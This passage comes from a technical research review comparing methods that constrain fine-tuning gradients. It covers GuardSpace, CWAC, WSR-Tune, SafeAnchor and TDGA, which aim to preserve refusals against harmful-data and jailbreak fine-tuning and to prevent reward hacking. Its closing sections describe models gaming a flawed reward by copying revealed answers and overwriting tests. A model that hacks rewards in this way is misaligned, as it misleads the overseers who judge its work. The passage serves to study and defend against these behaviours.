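Sun and colleagues don't report error bars, but the sizes of the tests give some idea of the noise. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so in supervised training the model answered 34 correctly with no projection, 44 with fixed directions and 156 with a refresh every 30 steps. The choice of questions can't explain the gap between 156 and the other two counts, though a second training run might give a different result. IFEval has only 541 prompts. In preference training, the scores with fixed directions and with a refresh every 5 steps differ by 14 prompts, which could easily be chance.

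The SimpleQA scores are less clear, because the directions may have protected the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge. The safety data taught the model to refuse, and a model that declines a factual question scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer. That would explain why SimpleQA collapsed while MMLU barely moved. An experiment that replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems also supports this reading. Refreshed directions still brought SimpleQA to 3.44 in supervised training, though arithmetic has little to do with recalling facts.

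The choice of reference data mattered as much as refreshing. In supervised training, the SimpleQA score reached only 1.16 with just the helpfulness direction, refreshed as usual, compared with 3.70 with just the truthfulness direction. Using only the helpfulness direction did about as badly as using outdated directions from the right data.

The researchers also tried GPM, the continual-learning method that freezes a layer's response to old inputs. Its SimpleQA score was 1.06, close to that of the fixed gradient directions, but its IFEval score was 61.92, about two thirds of the way back to the original. Both kinds of fixed constraint therefore failed on SimpleQA, but only the fixed gradient directions also failed on IFEval.

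Staleness doesn't explain some of the results. In preference training, refreshing every 2 steps instead of every 10 made the model much safer, raising its StrongReject score from 65.04 to 80.59. Removing part of the safety gradient should slow safety training, if it has any effect. The improvement suggests that refreshing changed training in some way other than by protecting general skills.

### What else a refresh changes

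Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of fixed directions to staleness, but each refresh both computes the gradients at newer weights and draws a new batch of reference examples. Separating their effects would take four runs, and the experiment includes only two of them.

| | Same batch throughout | New batch at each refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the starting weights | Fixed directions | Missing |
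| Gradients at the current weights | Missing | Refreshed directions |

Part of the gain from refreshing may therefore come from better estimates of the directions rather than from tracking their drift. The learning rate makes this plausible. It was only 10⁻⁶, so with an optimiser like Adam no weight could have moved by much more than 0.0002 in 234 steps. Either the directions turned very quickly over that short distance, or the fixed pair was a poor estimate from the start.

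A single batch can easily produce poor directions. *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in *GaLore*'s setting, where the optimiser keeps only the strongest directions of one batch's gradient. Near a minimum of the loss, the true gradient is small compared with the noise from the choice of batch. The paper constructs an example in which the strongest directions contain only noise, so training never reaches the minimum. Using a much larger batch for the refresh alone fixed the problem.

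The original Qwen model had already been trained extensively on helpful and truthful answers, so its true reference gradients were probably small too. If so, a pair of directions computed before safety training could be mostly noise.

However, drawing new batches wouldn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the true direction stays fixed and each estimate contains as much noise as signal. Blocking any one such estimate removes half of a push along the true direction, so replacing it with another leaves the average protection unchanged. New batches would then help mainly by making the result depend less on one unlucky draw. The experiments with smaller reference sets also count against this explanation. Cutting each set from 200 examples to 50 left SimpleQA at 3.35 in supervised training and 3.37 in preference training, so the method doesn't seem to need many different examples.

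A third possibility is that damage makes the reference gradient easier to measure. Because of curvature, the reference gradient changes as safety training moves the weights. If it was close to zero at the start, almost all of the new gradient comes from the damage already done. Refreshing the gradient captures this damage and blocks further movement of the same kind, whereas a fixed pair has nothing useful to block. This kind of tracking may matter less for reward hacking, because the gradient on a hacking answer is usually far from zero before training, so a fixed block would start with a better direction.

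The test that takes the least compute to narrow down the cause is to compute the fixed pair from all 200 examples in each set. If the SimpleQA score then recovers without any refresh, the problem was noise. If it doesn't, the developer still has to run the other missing comparison, which recomputes the gradients on the same batch at newer weights.

Refreshing took fairly little time in this experiment. Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. The usual alternative, mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data, took 4 hours 5 minutes. The run with projection took 61% longer than the run without it but processed only 11% more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Most of the extra time probably went on projecting gradients with 7.6 billion entries at every step rather than on computing new directions. A fixed constraint needs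 that projection too, so a longer interval might not have saved much time.

### Refreshing in memory-saving optimisers

Memory-saving optimisers provide more data on refresh intervals, though they refresh their subspaces so that the model can keep learning in new directions. *GaLore* recomputes its subspace every 200 steps in its main experiments. In a test on a 130-million-weight model, intervals between 50 and 1,000 steps worked about equally well, while much shorter and much longer ones slowed training. Smaller subspaces needed more frequent refreshes.

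Mahdavinia and Mahdavi (2025), in *Low-rank Momentum Factorization for Memory Efficient Training*, tested the same scheme on a GPT-2 model with intervals of 10, 25, 75, 150 and 300 steps. Refreshing every 10 or 25 steps gave slightly worse predictions than refreshing every 150. They suggest that frequent changes disrupt the optimiser's running averages.

This problem arises because *GaLore* saves memory by storing those averages as coordinates within the subspace, and a refresh changes which directions the coordinates refer to. Su, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *GaLore 2* that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so two nearly identical gradients can produce u at one refresh and −u at the next. A stored momentum of 3 along u then becomes 3 along −u, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. They found the effect negligible at refresh intervals of 200 to 500 steps and used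 500.

A blocking constraint doesn't have this problem. Its projection subtracts u(uᵀg), which is the same for u and −u, and its optimiser keeps averages for all the weights. The developer only has to remove the momentum's component along the new directions at each refresh. So the poor results at 10 and 25 steps are no reason to avoid short intervals when blocking a behaviour.

Frequent subspace changes can work even in a permitting method if the optimiser handles them smoothly. Mahdavinia and Mahdavi's optimiser, MoFaSGD, adjusts its subspace slightly at every step. With 32 directions per weight matrix, it reached a validation loss of 3.72, compared with 3.90 for *GaLore*. The two optimisers also scale their updates differently, so the smoother refresh may not account for the whole gap.

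For these optimisers, decomposing the gradient takes up most of the refresh time, because training has already computed the gradient itself. Su and colleagues report that the decomposition takes up to 20 minutes per refresh for a model with 7 billion weights, and they made it about 15 times faster with a randomised method that lost no accuracy. *Q-GaLore* (Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) reports about 10 minutes on a single graphics card, which adds up to 50 hours for 300 refreshes over 150,000 training steps.

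To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues gave each layer its own interval. They had noticed that some layers' subspaces settled early in training, some stayed stable only for a while, and others kept changing to the end. Under their rule, a layer's interval doubles if the cosine similarity between each new set of directions and the previous one stays at or above a threshold, such as 0.4, for several refreshes in a row. Training went about as well as before with 36% of the original number of decompositions, which would save about 32 hours in the larger run.

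Setting the interval layer by layer would suit a blocking constraint, but the threshold would be too low. For a single blocked direction, a cosine of 0.4 between the old and new behaviour gradients means a leakage of 0.92, so the rule would treat the direction as stable even though the constraint had almost stopped working. The rule also only lengthens intervals, so it would respond slowly if a direction stayed stable for a while and then changed.

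### Fixed intervals and distance

With a fixed interval, the developer has to choose a number of steps in advance. Curvature makes the behaviour grow roughly with the square of the distance since the last refresh, as in the earlier two-weight example. If the model moves at a steady speed, growth after s steps is about as², for some constant a. A run of T steps with a refresh every K steps contains T/K intervals, so the total growth is

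(T/K) × aK² = aTK,

compared with aT² for a fixed constraint. Refreshing every 30 steps in a 234-step run would therefore leave 13% of the growth that a fixed constraint allows. Halving the interval would halve the remaining growth and double the number of refreshes.

Noise in the directions adds a further cT of growth, which doesn't depend on the interval. Once aK is smaller than c, the developer gains more from using more examples at each refresh than from refreshing more often. The supervised results of Sun and colleagues would fit this, since intervals of 5, 15 and 30 steps gave nearly the same SimpleQA score. In preference training at the same learning rate, 10 steps was noticeably worse than 5, so an interval that works for one kind of training may be too long for another.

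Setting the interval in steps also wastes refreshes when the learning rate changes. Sun and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first tenth of the run and then lowered it gradually towards zero. By step 210, when the supervised run computed its last pair of directions, the rate had fallen to about 3% of its peak, so there was little movement left to constrain. The developer could instead refresh whenever the weights have moved a set distance since the last refresh. This distance takes little compute to measure, and using it would concentrate the same number of refreshes where the model changes fastest. But the rule assumes that the direction turns at a similar rate per unit of distance throughout the run, which the developer would have to check.

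### Refreshing when leakage rises

A developer can also refresh only when the blocked directions have become outdated. At regular checks, the training code computes the current behaviour gradient and refreshes if its leakage exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be higher than the leakage between two estimates made at the same weights, or noise alone will trigger a refresh at every check.

Checking for leakage takes almost as much compute as refreshing the blocked direction. With one blocked direction, the new behaviour gradient only has to be scaled to length 1 to become the new direction, so a developer who has computed it to measure leakage might as well use it. In *GaLore*, by contrast, training already computes the gradient, but decomposing it takes a lot of compute.

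A leakage trigger therefore makes most sense when the check uses fewer examples than the refresh, or when the developer wants to avoid unnecessary changes to the constraint. Another check, which needs less compute, is to measure the probability the model assigns to a stored set of hacking answers. This takes only a forward pass, about a third of the compute of a full gradient. It also measures the behaviour itself, so it wouldn't react to a gradient that had turned while the behaviour was becoming rarer. But it reacts only after the behaviour has grown somewhat, and it can miss a new kind of hack that the stored answers don't include.

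### Keeping the old directions

Each refresh can replace the old directions or add to them. Replacing them keeps the constraint small but lets the model move along the old directions again. If the behaviour gradient later turns back towards those directions, the behaviour can grow until the next refresh.

Adding directions, unlike replacing them, also reduces noise. Suppose again that the true direction stays the same and each estimate has as much noise as signal. Blocking one estimate gives a leakage of 0.71. Blocking J independent estimates reduces leakage to 1/√(J + 1), or 0.33 for eight estimates. Averaging the eight into one direction would give the same leakage but use one dimension instead of eight. Keeping them separate is worth the extra dimensions only if the true direction is also turning.

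Memory limits how many directions the developer can keep. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, storing every direction from sixteen refreshes that each add two would take nearly 490 gigabytes. The developer could periodically decompose the whole collection and keep only the strongest directions.

A growing constraint can also block the intended task. In the two-weight example, adding the second direction stopped all learning. A large model has far more directions in which it can still learn, but successive behaviour gradients may turn towards the changes the task requires, and each added direction would then remove something the task needs. A developer who adds directions should therefore log what share of the ordinary training gradient the constraint removes, and drop some of the old directions if that share rises steadily.

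### Examples that don't exist yet

All of these schemes require the developer to compute gradients at the current weights on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Sun and colleagues could easily get the examples they needed, because questions with correct answers exist before training and the answers stay correct throughout. A developer who wants to preserve refusals is in a similar position. For reward hacking, the most useful examples are hacks that the current model would write, and there may be none before the behaviour appears.

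The developer can recompute gradients on stored hacking answers, written by hand or by another model, whenever they like. The cost is small. Suppose that each training step uses 512 attempts, and that each refresh uses 100 pairs of hacking and honest answers. A refresh every 10 steps then adds 200 gradients to the 5,120 that training needs anyway, or about 4%. (This leaves out the projection at every step, which a fixed constraint needs as well.)

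Using the model's own hacks is much harder when they are rare. If one attempt in a thousand is a hack, collecting 100 hacks takes about 195 steps, but hacking normally took over within about 50 steps in Deng and colleagues' reward-hacking runs. Collection takes 20 steps if one attempt in a hundred is a hack, and two if one in ten is. So fresh examples become plentiful only when training is already reinforcing the behaviour.

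The developer can get examples of hacks earlier by adding an instruction to the prompt that tells the current model to overwrite the tests. The developer then keeps the answers that do so and computes their gradients with the instruction removed. These answers would at least be in the model's current style. But they would cover only the hacks the developer thought to request, and an answer written under instruction may have a different gradient from one the model finds by itself.

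Once real hacks start to appear, the developer needs a detector to pick them out, and early in training most of the answers it flags may be honest. These false positives do less damage if the developer subtracts the average gradient of ordinary honest answers. If a quarter of the flagged answers are hacks and the rest are typical honest ones, the subtraction leaves a quarter of the difference between hacks and honest answers. This still points in the right direction, but with the same noise, estimating it equally well takes about 16 times as many flagged answers as it would if all of them were hacks. If the honest answers it flags are mostly of one type, such as very short ones, their gradients won't cancel, and each refresh will block part of what the model needs to write answers of that type.

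## How long fixed constraints have preserved refusals in fine-tuning

Refusals are probably the easiest behaviour to protect with a fixed constraint. A developer can collect harmful prompts before training starts, and they look quite different from the mathematics problems or film reviews in the new training data. Several methods use the harmful prompts to compute a protected subspace once, on the original safe model, and keep it throughout fine-tuning. Some of these methods preserve refusals almost perfectly, though few experiments ran long enough to show whether the protection weakens with more training.

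### GuardSpace

The strongest results come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*. Their method, GuardSpace, passes 520 harmful prompts through the safe model and records the inputs X that reach each linear layer. It then computes C = XXᵀ and finds the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, which are the directions that harmful prompts never use. With these as the columns of Q, the matrix P = QQᵀ keeps the unused directions and removes the rest. Each layer then computes

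(W′ + BAP)x,

where W′ is frozen and training changes only the adapter, B and A. For any recorded harmful input, Px = 0, so the adapter has no effect on it.

Suppose a layer has three inputs, and harmful prompts use only the first two. If training gives one row of BA the values (5, −2, 3), P turns that row into (0, 0, 3). The layer's output then stays the same for a harmful input of (1, 4, 0) but changes by 6 for an input of (1, 4, 2) from the new task.

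Because P is part of the layer rather than a correction to the gradient, AdamW can't restore the removed directions. However momentum, rescaling or weight decay changes A and B, their product is still multiplied by P.

GuardSpace also initialises the adapter with the components of W that respond least to harmful prompts. It finds them by decomposing WC, in which the components that respond most have the largest singular values. It moves the 128 weakest components into the adapter and freezes the others. Setting W′ = W − BAP at the start leaves the model's initial behaviour unchanged.

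Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama 2 7B Chat, which they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems from GSM8K mixed with 10% harmful examples. They used a classifier to judge the model's answers to harmful prompts that were not in the training data. Before fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 2.4% of the answers as unsafe.

| | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
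| Ordinary adapter | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all the protection, and it doesn't reduce accuracy below that of an ordinary adapter. The full method did about as well on other tasks and models. Compared with an ordinary adapter, it cut unsafe answers from 48.0% to 1.2% on sentiment classification and from 17.6% to 2.4% on news classification. On GSM8K, they fell from 30.0% to 3.2% for Qwen2 7B and from 50.0% to 2.8% for Gemma 2 9B.

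GuardSpace also kept unsafe answers rare when the training data included more harmful examples. As the share of these examples rose from zero to 20%, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.8% to 60.0% with the ordinary adapter, but stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% with GuardSpace and showed no upward trend. This is some evidence that a fixed constraint can keep blocking unwanted behaviour even when training directly encourages it. But GuardSpace, like GPM, freezes the model's response to a class of prompts, so it is poorly suited to preventing reward hacking.

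### Why these directions don't go stale

GuardSpace has an advantage over constraints built from gradients, because its projector would not need refreshing if it worked perfectly in every layer that has an adapter. The recorded prompts would then produce the same activations after training as before, so recomputing C at a later checkpoint would give the same C and the same P.

A behaviour gradient doesn't have this property, even in the same model. It also depends on the error signal passed back from later layers through the changed weights, so its direction can change even when every activation on the harmful prompts stays the same. Du and colleagues saw a weaker version of GuardSpace's advantage with their ProCon penalty, which also kept the recomputed refusal directions closer to the originals.

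In practice the protection is only approximate. Even 520 prompts of ten words each would give more than 5,000 input vectors, and most layers in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 inputs. Those vectors would normally extend at least slightly in every direction, so few if any eigenvalues would be exactly zero, and the method presumably has to count very small ones as zero. The adapter then has a small effect on harmful prompts, and this effect grows in proportion to how far the adapter has moved.

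New harmful prompts may also involve directions that the recorded prompts didn't cover. With only 120 recorded prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% with more than about 220. This failure exists from the start of training, so it isn't evidence that the constraint decays as training continues.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the protection decayed by training for eight passes through the data and measuring how often the model complied with another set of harmful requests. Compliance stayed near its lowest level throughout with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it. This does not support Springer and colleagues' prediction that a projection protects only temporarily. However, the unprotected model also stayed fairly safe for most of the run, so only the last pass or two seriously tested the projector.

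### Coupled weight and activation constraints

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses almost the same projection in a harder setting, where training can change all the weights. Its method, CWAC, protects the last matrix of the feed-forward block in the middle layers. It computes C from that matrix's inputs on harmful prompts, keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a small threshold, and multiplies each later gradient by the resulting projection. The attention matrices and the rest of the feed-forward block train without this constraint.

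This leaves gaps that GuardSpace doesn't have. If a protected matrix changes from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW while its input changes from h₀ to h₀ + Δh, its output changes by

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀ + ΔWΔh.

The projection makes only the middle term close to zero. The first term comes from training elsewhere in the network. The paper drops the last term because it is negligible for small changes, but it grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so it matters more over a long run. CWAC also projects the gradient before AdamW processes it, so some of the removed component can return.

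To limit the first term, CWAC adds a penalty on activations. A sparse autoencoder, trained on about 100 million tokens, identifies 100 features associated with refusals. At every step, the current model is run on a batch of harmful prompts, and the penalty is the squared difference between its values for these features and the original model's. These target values are fixed, but the gradient of the penalty is computed at the current weights, so it changes as the model is trained. Only the projection, the other half of the method, tests a fixed constraint.

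The paper's ablation separates the two. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts, averaged over separate runs on sentiment, news and mathematics data. (The averages come from the scores for the individual tasks, because two of the printed averages don't match them.)

| | No constraint | Projection only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
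| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The fixed projection alone prevented about two thirds of the unsafe answers and lowered average task accuracy by two or three points. Adding the penalty helped in three models, but Mistral was safer without it. Differences of a few points may be noise, since Llama 3's score after training on news with no constraint was 65% in the main comparison and 44% in the ablation.

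The task scores also need some caution, because CWAC's Llama 2 7B solved 73% of its GSM8K test problems, compared with 28% for GuardSpace and about 40% in another recent comparison using the same model.

For a developer worried that the protection will decay, the most useful test varied the learning rate, with five passes through the data each time. A higher rate moves the weights further in the same number of steps. As the rate rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, unsafe answers rose from 53% to 80% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 35% to 68% with CWAC. The increase was 33 points with CWAC and 27 with ordinary fine-tuning, so CWAC's advantage shrank from 18 points to 12, although the paper presents it as the more stable method. This is consistent with the constraint becoming less effective as the weights move. The test doesn't show which part of CWAC failed, because it used both constraints together.

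CWAC also became less effective as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data grew. When they made up 5% of the sentiment data, 10.5% of Llama 2's answers were unsafe; at 50%, 30.8% were. GuardSpace showed no such rise, but it was tested only up to 20%.

### RefusalGuard and SPF

*RefusalGuard* freezes the model's original weights and trains small edits to its activations. Before training, it computes refusal directions in each edited layer. The training loss then penalises ‖P(h̃ − h)‖², where h and h̃ are the activations before and after an edit, and P projects onto the refusal directions. The edited models complied with harmful requests about as rarely as the original models did.

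The study also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples without the penalty. As training continued, harmful prompts produced less activation along the original refusal directions, the recomputed directions turned further away from the originals, and a growing share of each update fell inside the original refusal subspace. Compliance rose alongside these changes. This supports protecting that subspace, but RefusalGuard can't show how long a constraint on the weights would last, because the weights don't change.

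SPF, from *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), extracts a few directions from the gradients of a safety loss, according to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. It removes the task gradient's component along those directions only when the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient. This resembles A-GEM's one-sided rule and would let through updates that happen to strengthen refusals. It isn't clear from that description how often SPF recomputes the directions, so it may not be a fixed constraint.

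### A head-to-head comparison

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* also compares several fixed constraints under the same conditions. Its method, WSR-Tune, records each layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals and uses the eigenvectors U of their covariance as new axes. It rewrites the weight matrix W as WU and measures how strongly the safety loss depends on each entry, then freezes the 10% to which the loss is most sensitive and trains the rest. The axes and frozen entries stay fixed throughout training. The optimiser works directly on the entries of WU, so Adam's rescaling can't move a frozen one.

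The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on GSM8K, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no constraint | 20.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| All weights, WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Adapter, no constraint | 25.9% | 21.6% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
| Adapter, SaLoRA | 30.8% | 17.8% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
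| Adapter, Safe LoRA | 8.3% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Adapter, WSR version | 7.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

Qwen2.5 lost almost no refusals even without a constraint, so it is a weak test of the methods. In the two Llama models, WSR-Tune prevented most of the loss of refusals. The smaller Llama model scored 39.0% on GSM8K with WSR-Tune and 41.2% without a constraint.

SaLoRA is the clearest failure of a fixed projection in this literature. It estimates 32 directions that matter for safety in each layer's output and stops the adapter from changing the output along them. It left the model less safe than an ordinary adapter in 9 of the 11 comparisons across the paper's models and tasks. GuardSpace also uses a fixed projection based on activations, but it stops the adapter from changing the output for harmful inputs at all. SaLoRA's adapter can still change the output for those inputs along thousands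 of other directions. SaLoRA also starts its adapter from values fitted to the new task, which may account for some of the loss of safety.

Safe LoRA also uses a fixed subspace, but applies it only once, after training. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it derives the subspace from the difference between the aligned and unaligned models' weights, then projects onto it any part of the finished adapter that differs too much from its own projection. In Llama 2 7B, this reduced harm but also lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 31.1%. That result is consistent with the finding in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that such directions contribute to useful learning as well as safety.

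It is less certain that WSR-Tune works because of the updates it blocks. Freezing 1% of the entries protected Llama 2 7B as well as freezing 10% did, with success rates of 6.8% and 6.9%. Perhaps freezing a few entries provides nearly all the protection. But running AdamW along new axes changes the path of training even with nothing frozen, which could also explain the result. The published freeze ratios start at 1%, so they don't separate the two explanations.

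The choice of axes may also matter less than the paper argues. Freezing the most sensitive 10% of the original weights gave a success rate of 9.2%, compared with 6.9% for WSR-Tune. But WSR-Tune's rate rose to 9.1% when the researchers halved the data used to choose the frozen entries, so the difference could be due to chance.

The comparison doesn't include GuardSpace or CWAC. It also measures safety after only one length of training, so it shows how the methods rank at that point but not whether their protection was fading.

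### Several domains in sequence

*SafeAnchor* moves the model much further by training it on one subject after another. The main experiment trains Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, for 938 steps each.

SafeAnchor uses gradients from 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers to compute an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer's low-rank adapter. It keeps enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the total sensitivity, which takes about eight per layer. During training it removes these directions from the task gradient, fully in layers where safety is most sensitive and partly in the others. It also penalises changes to the model's answers to safety examples, and runs 200 steps of extra safety training if refusals fall too far.

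After each domain, SafeAnchor recomputes the eigenvectors at the new weights, combines them with the old ones and keeps the strongest directions. One ablation leaves this step out. The safety score in the table averages refusals, truthfulness and absence of bias, and higher scores are better.

| | Safety | Performance in the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary adapter | 43.6 | 62.7 |
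| SafeAnchor without recomputation | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor still prevented about three quarters of the loss in safety over some 2,800 steps without recomputing its directions, compared with 87% when it recomputed them. The 5.1-point gap in safety between the two versions is several times the variation between repeated runs, so refreshing the directions probably did help. But the version without recomputation kept the penalty and the extra safety training, both of which respond to the current model, so a fixed projection alone would probably have scored lower.

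*SafeAnchor* also measured how far the sensitive directions turned. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.91 after the first domain, and 0.82 between the start and the end of all three. The paper describes this change as smooth, which is fair compared with unrelated subspaces, whose cosine would be 0.006, but the implied leakage is less reassuring. If all the directions turned equally, a cosine of 0.91 means a leakage of 0.41, and 0.82 means 0.57. Both figures could understate the turn, because every estimate used the same 500 examples and the later subspaces may already include some of the earlier directions.

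Safety fell surprisingly little given how much leakage there was. This may be partly because training on the medical, legal and programming data doesn't specifically discourage refusals, so only a small part of each update falls along the leaked directions. The same leakage could reduce safety more in training that rewards the unwanted behaviour.

SafeAnchor also initialises a new adapter for each domain, which could invalidate its stored directions. If each adapter's A matrix starts with new random numbers, a direction stored for the old adapter corresponds to a different change in the full weight matrix. It would then stop matching even if the model's sensitivities hadn't changed. The high cosines suggest that the adapters did share some coordinates. If they didn't, part of the 5.1-point gap reflects this mismatch instead of a change in the directions to which the model is sensitive.

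Blocking the directions completely in every layer gave a safety score of 79.6, lower than the 82.4 for partial blocking without the penalty or extra safety training. On a simple account of projection, the stricter block should protect refusals at least as well. Perhaps it forces training to make larger changes elsewhere, but the paper doesn't test this.

The researchers later extended the sequence to finance and science. SafeAnchor's safety score fell from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6, while an ordinary adapter ended at 24.9. The steady loss of about two points per domain is roughly what one would expect if damage grows between refreshes and each refresh returns it to a low rate. With a fixed subspace, curvature should make the loss accelerate, but the extension did not test a fixed version.

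### How far the models moved

The next table compares the runs. For the methods that use AdamW, the number of steps times the peak learning rate is a rough upper limit on how far any one trained parameter can move. The actual distance is usually much smaller because steps partly cancel and the learning rate often falls during training. Measuring ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ directly would be better.

| Method | What training changes | Steps | Peak learning rate | Steps × rate | When safety was measured |
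|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWAC | All weights | 15,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | After different numbers of passes |
| GuardSpace | Adapter, rank 128 | Up to 8 passes | – | – | During the 8 passes |
| WSR-Tune | Weight matrices, no adapter | About 1,400 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.07 | At the end |
| SaLoRA, Safe LoRA and WSR adapter | Adapter, rank 16 | About 1,400 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.42 | At the end |
| SafeAnchor, three domains | Adapter, rank 16 | 2,814 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 | After each domain |
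| SafeAnchor, five domains | Adapter, rank 16 | 4,690 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.94 | After each domain |
| RefusalGuard | Edits to activations | – | – | Original weights don't move | – |

(The figure of 1,400 assumes three passes through GSM8K's standard training set of 7,473 problems, in batches of 16. WSR-Tune used a lower rate of 10⁻⁵ for Gemma.)

Step counts can mislead when batch sizes differ. CWAC trained for 15,000 steps and SafeAnchor for 938 per domain, but CWAC used one example per step and SafeAnchor used 16, so CWAC's run and each SafeAnchor domain covered about 15,000 examples. Updates to adapters and full weights aren't directly comparable either, because a change in an adapter's B or A factor affects the full matrix only after multiplication by the other factor.

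Even so, how far training moves the model clearly isn't the only thing that decides whether a fixed constraint works. In Sun and colleagues' supervised experiment, fixed gradient directions failed to protect factual answers even though the number of steps times the learning rate was only about 0.0002. CWAC's projection prevented most of the harm when that product was more than a thousand times larger. The kind of direction blocked probably matters a great deal, since CWAC and GuardSpace block nearly everything that harmful prompts use, while Sun and colleagues blocked two gradients estimated from small batches. The experiments also involved different behaviours, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the kind of direction.

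GuardSpace's eight-pass curve is the best evidence that a fixed constraint can last, though CWAC's learning-rate sweep, the best evidence on the other side, shows that one can weaken. Running the fixed and refreshed versions of SafeAnchor through all five domains in its sequence, and measuring safety after each, would test this more directly. A safety gap between the two versions that widened with every domain would suggest that the fixed constraint decays, while a gap that appeared in the second domain and then stayed the same would suggest a mismatch between adapters.

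## What has been tried against reward hacking

The closest published test of a fixed constraint against reward hacking is by Deng and colleagues. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), computes its directions once, from clean training, and keeps them for the whole run. But it permits only updates along those directions, so it also removes updates unrelated to hacking.

### Keeping only trusted directions

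TDGA begins with a short warm-up, a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, it decomposes the change that the warm-up produced and takes the top K output directions as the columns of U. Each direction gets a weight from its singular value,

αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K).

With these weights on the diagonal of Λ, reinforcement learning then replaces every gradient G with

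U Λ Uᵀ G.

If the singular values are 6, 3 and 1, the gradient keeps 60% of its component along the strongest direction and 10% along the weakest. The weights always add up to 1, so the average weight falls from 1 at rank 1 to a tenth at rank 10. The constraint applies only to the output side, so even at rank 1, a matrix with 2,048 columns has 2,048 numbers free to change.

If the optimiser was Adam, the usual choice for language models, the permitted direction differed somewhat from the trusted one, u. At rank 1, the projected gradient has entries uᵢwⱼ, where w changes from step to step and u stays fixed. Adam divides each entry by its typical size, which cancels the size of uᵢ and leaves only its sign. Each matrix therefore still moves along one fixed output direction, made of the signs of u. If the entries of u follow a bell curve, this direction has a cosine of about 0.8 with u.

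Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems with a planted loophole. The prompt revealed the answer, so the model could earn the flawed reward by solving the problem or by copying. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. They compared TDGA with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which both favour flat regions of the loss. SAM computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

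In ordinary training, the flawed reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. Gradient regularisation and SAM delayed this only slightly. With TDGA at rank 1, the flawed reward had not reached that level by step 400. Deng and colleagues report ranks 5 and 10 as free of hacking only until step 200.

| | Ordinary training | Gradient regularisation | SAM | TDGA, rank 1 | TDGA, rank 5 | TDGA, rank 10 |
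|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| After 1 epoch | 0.190 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.532 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.514 | 0.529 | 0.510 |

With 1,498 held-out problems and one answer to each, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013. The difference between 0.00 and 0.51 is far too large to be noise in the test, but the differences between ranks could be noise, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that higher ranks preserve the true reward better.

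It is also unclear how much the trusted directions contributed, because the comparison has no run with random directions of the same rank. Morris and colleagues' adapter let a model learn a good deal of mathematics through 13 fixed random directions. A constraint that permits only random directions might therefore delay hacking too, simply by slowing down everything the model learns. The figures also omit the true reward before training. If it was already near 0.5, the constrained runs may have avoided hacking mainly because the model changed little.

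### How long the test lasted

The table's two epochs (passes through the data) are probably shorter than they sound. Each step used 8 GPUs × 4 examples × 64 accumulation steps, or 2,048 examples. If these are the model's completions, at 8 per problem, then a step covers 256 problems, an epoch takes about 95 steps and the table ends near step 190. (If they are problems, the table ends at step 24. The true reward in ordinary training would then have reached zero long before the flawed reward levelled off, which is hard to believe.)

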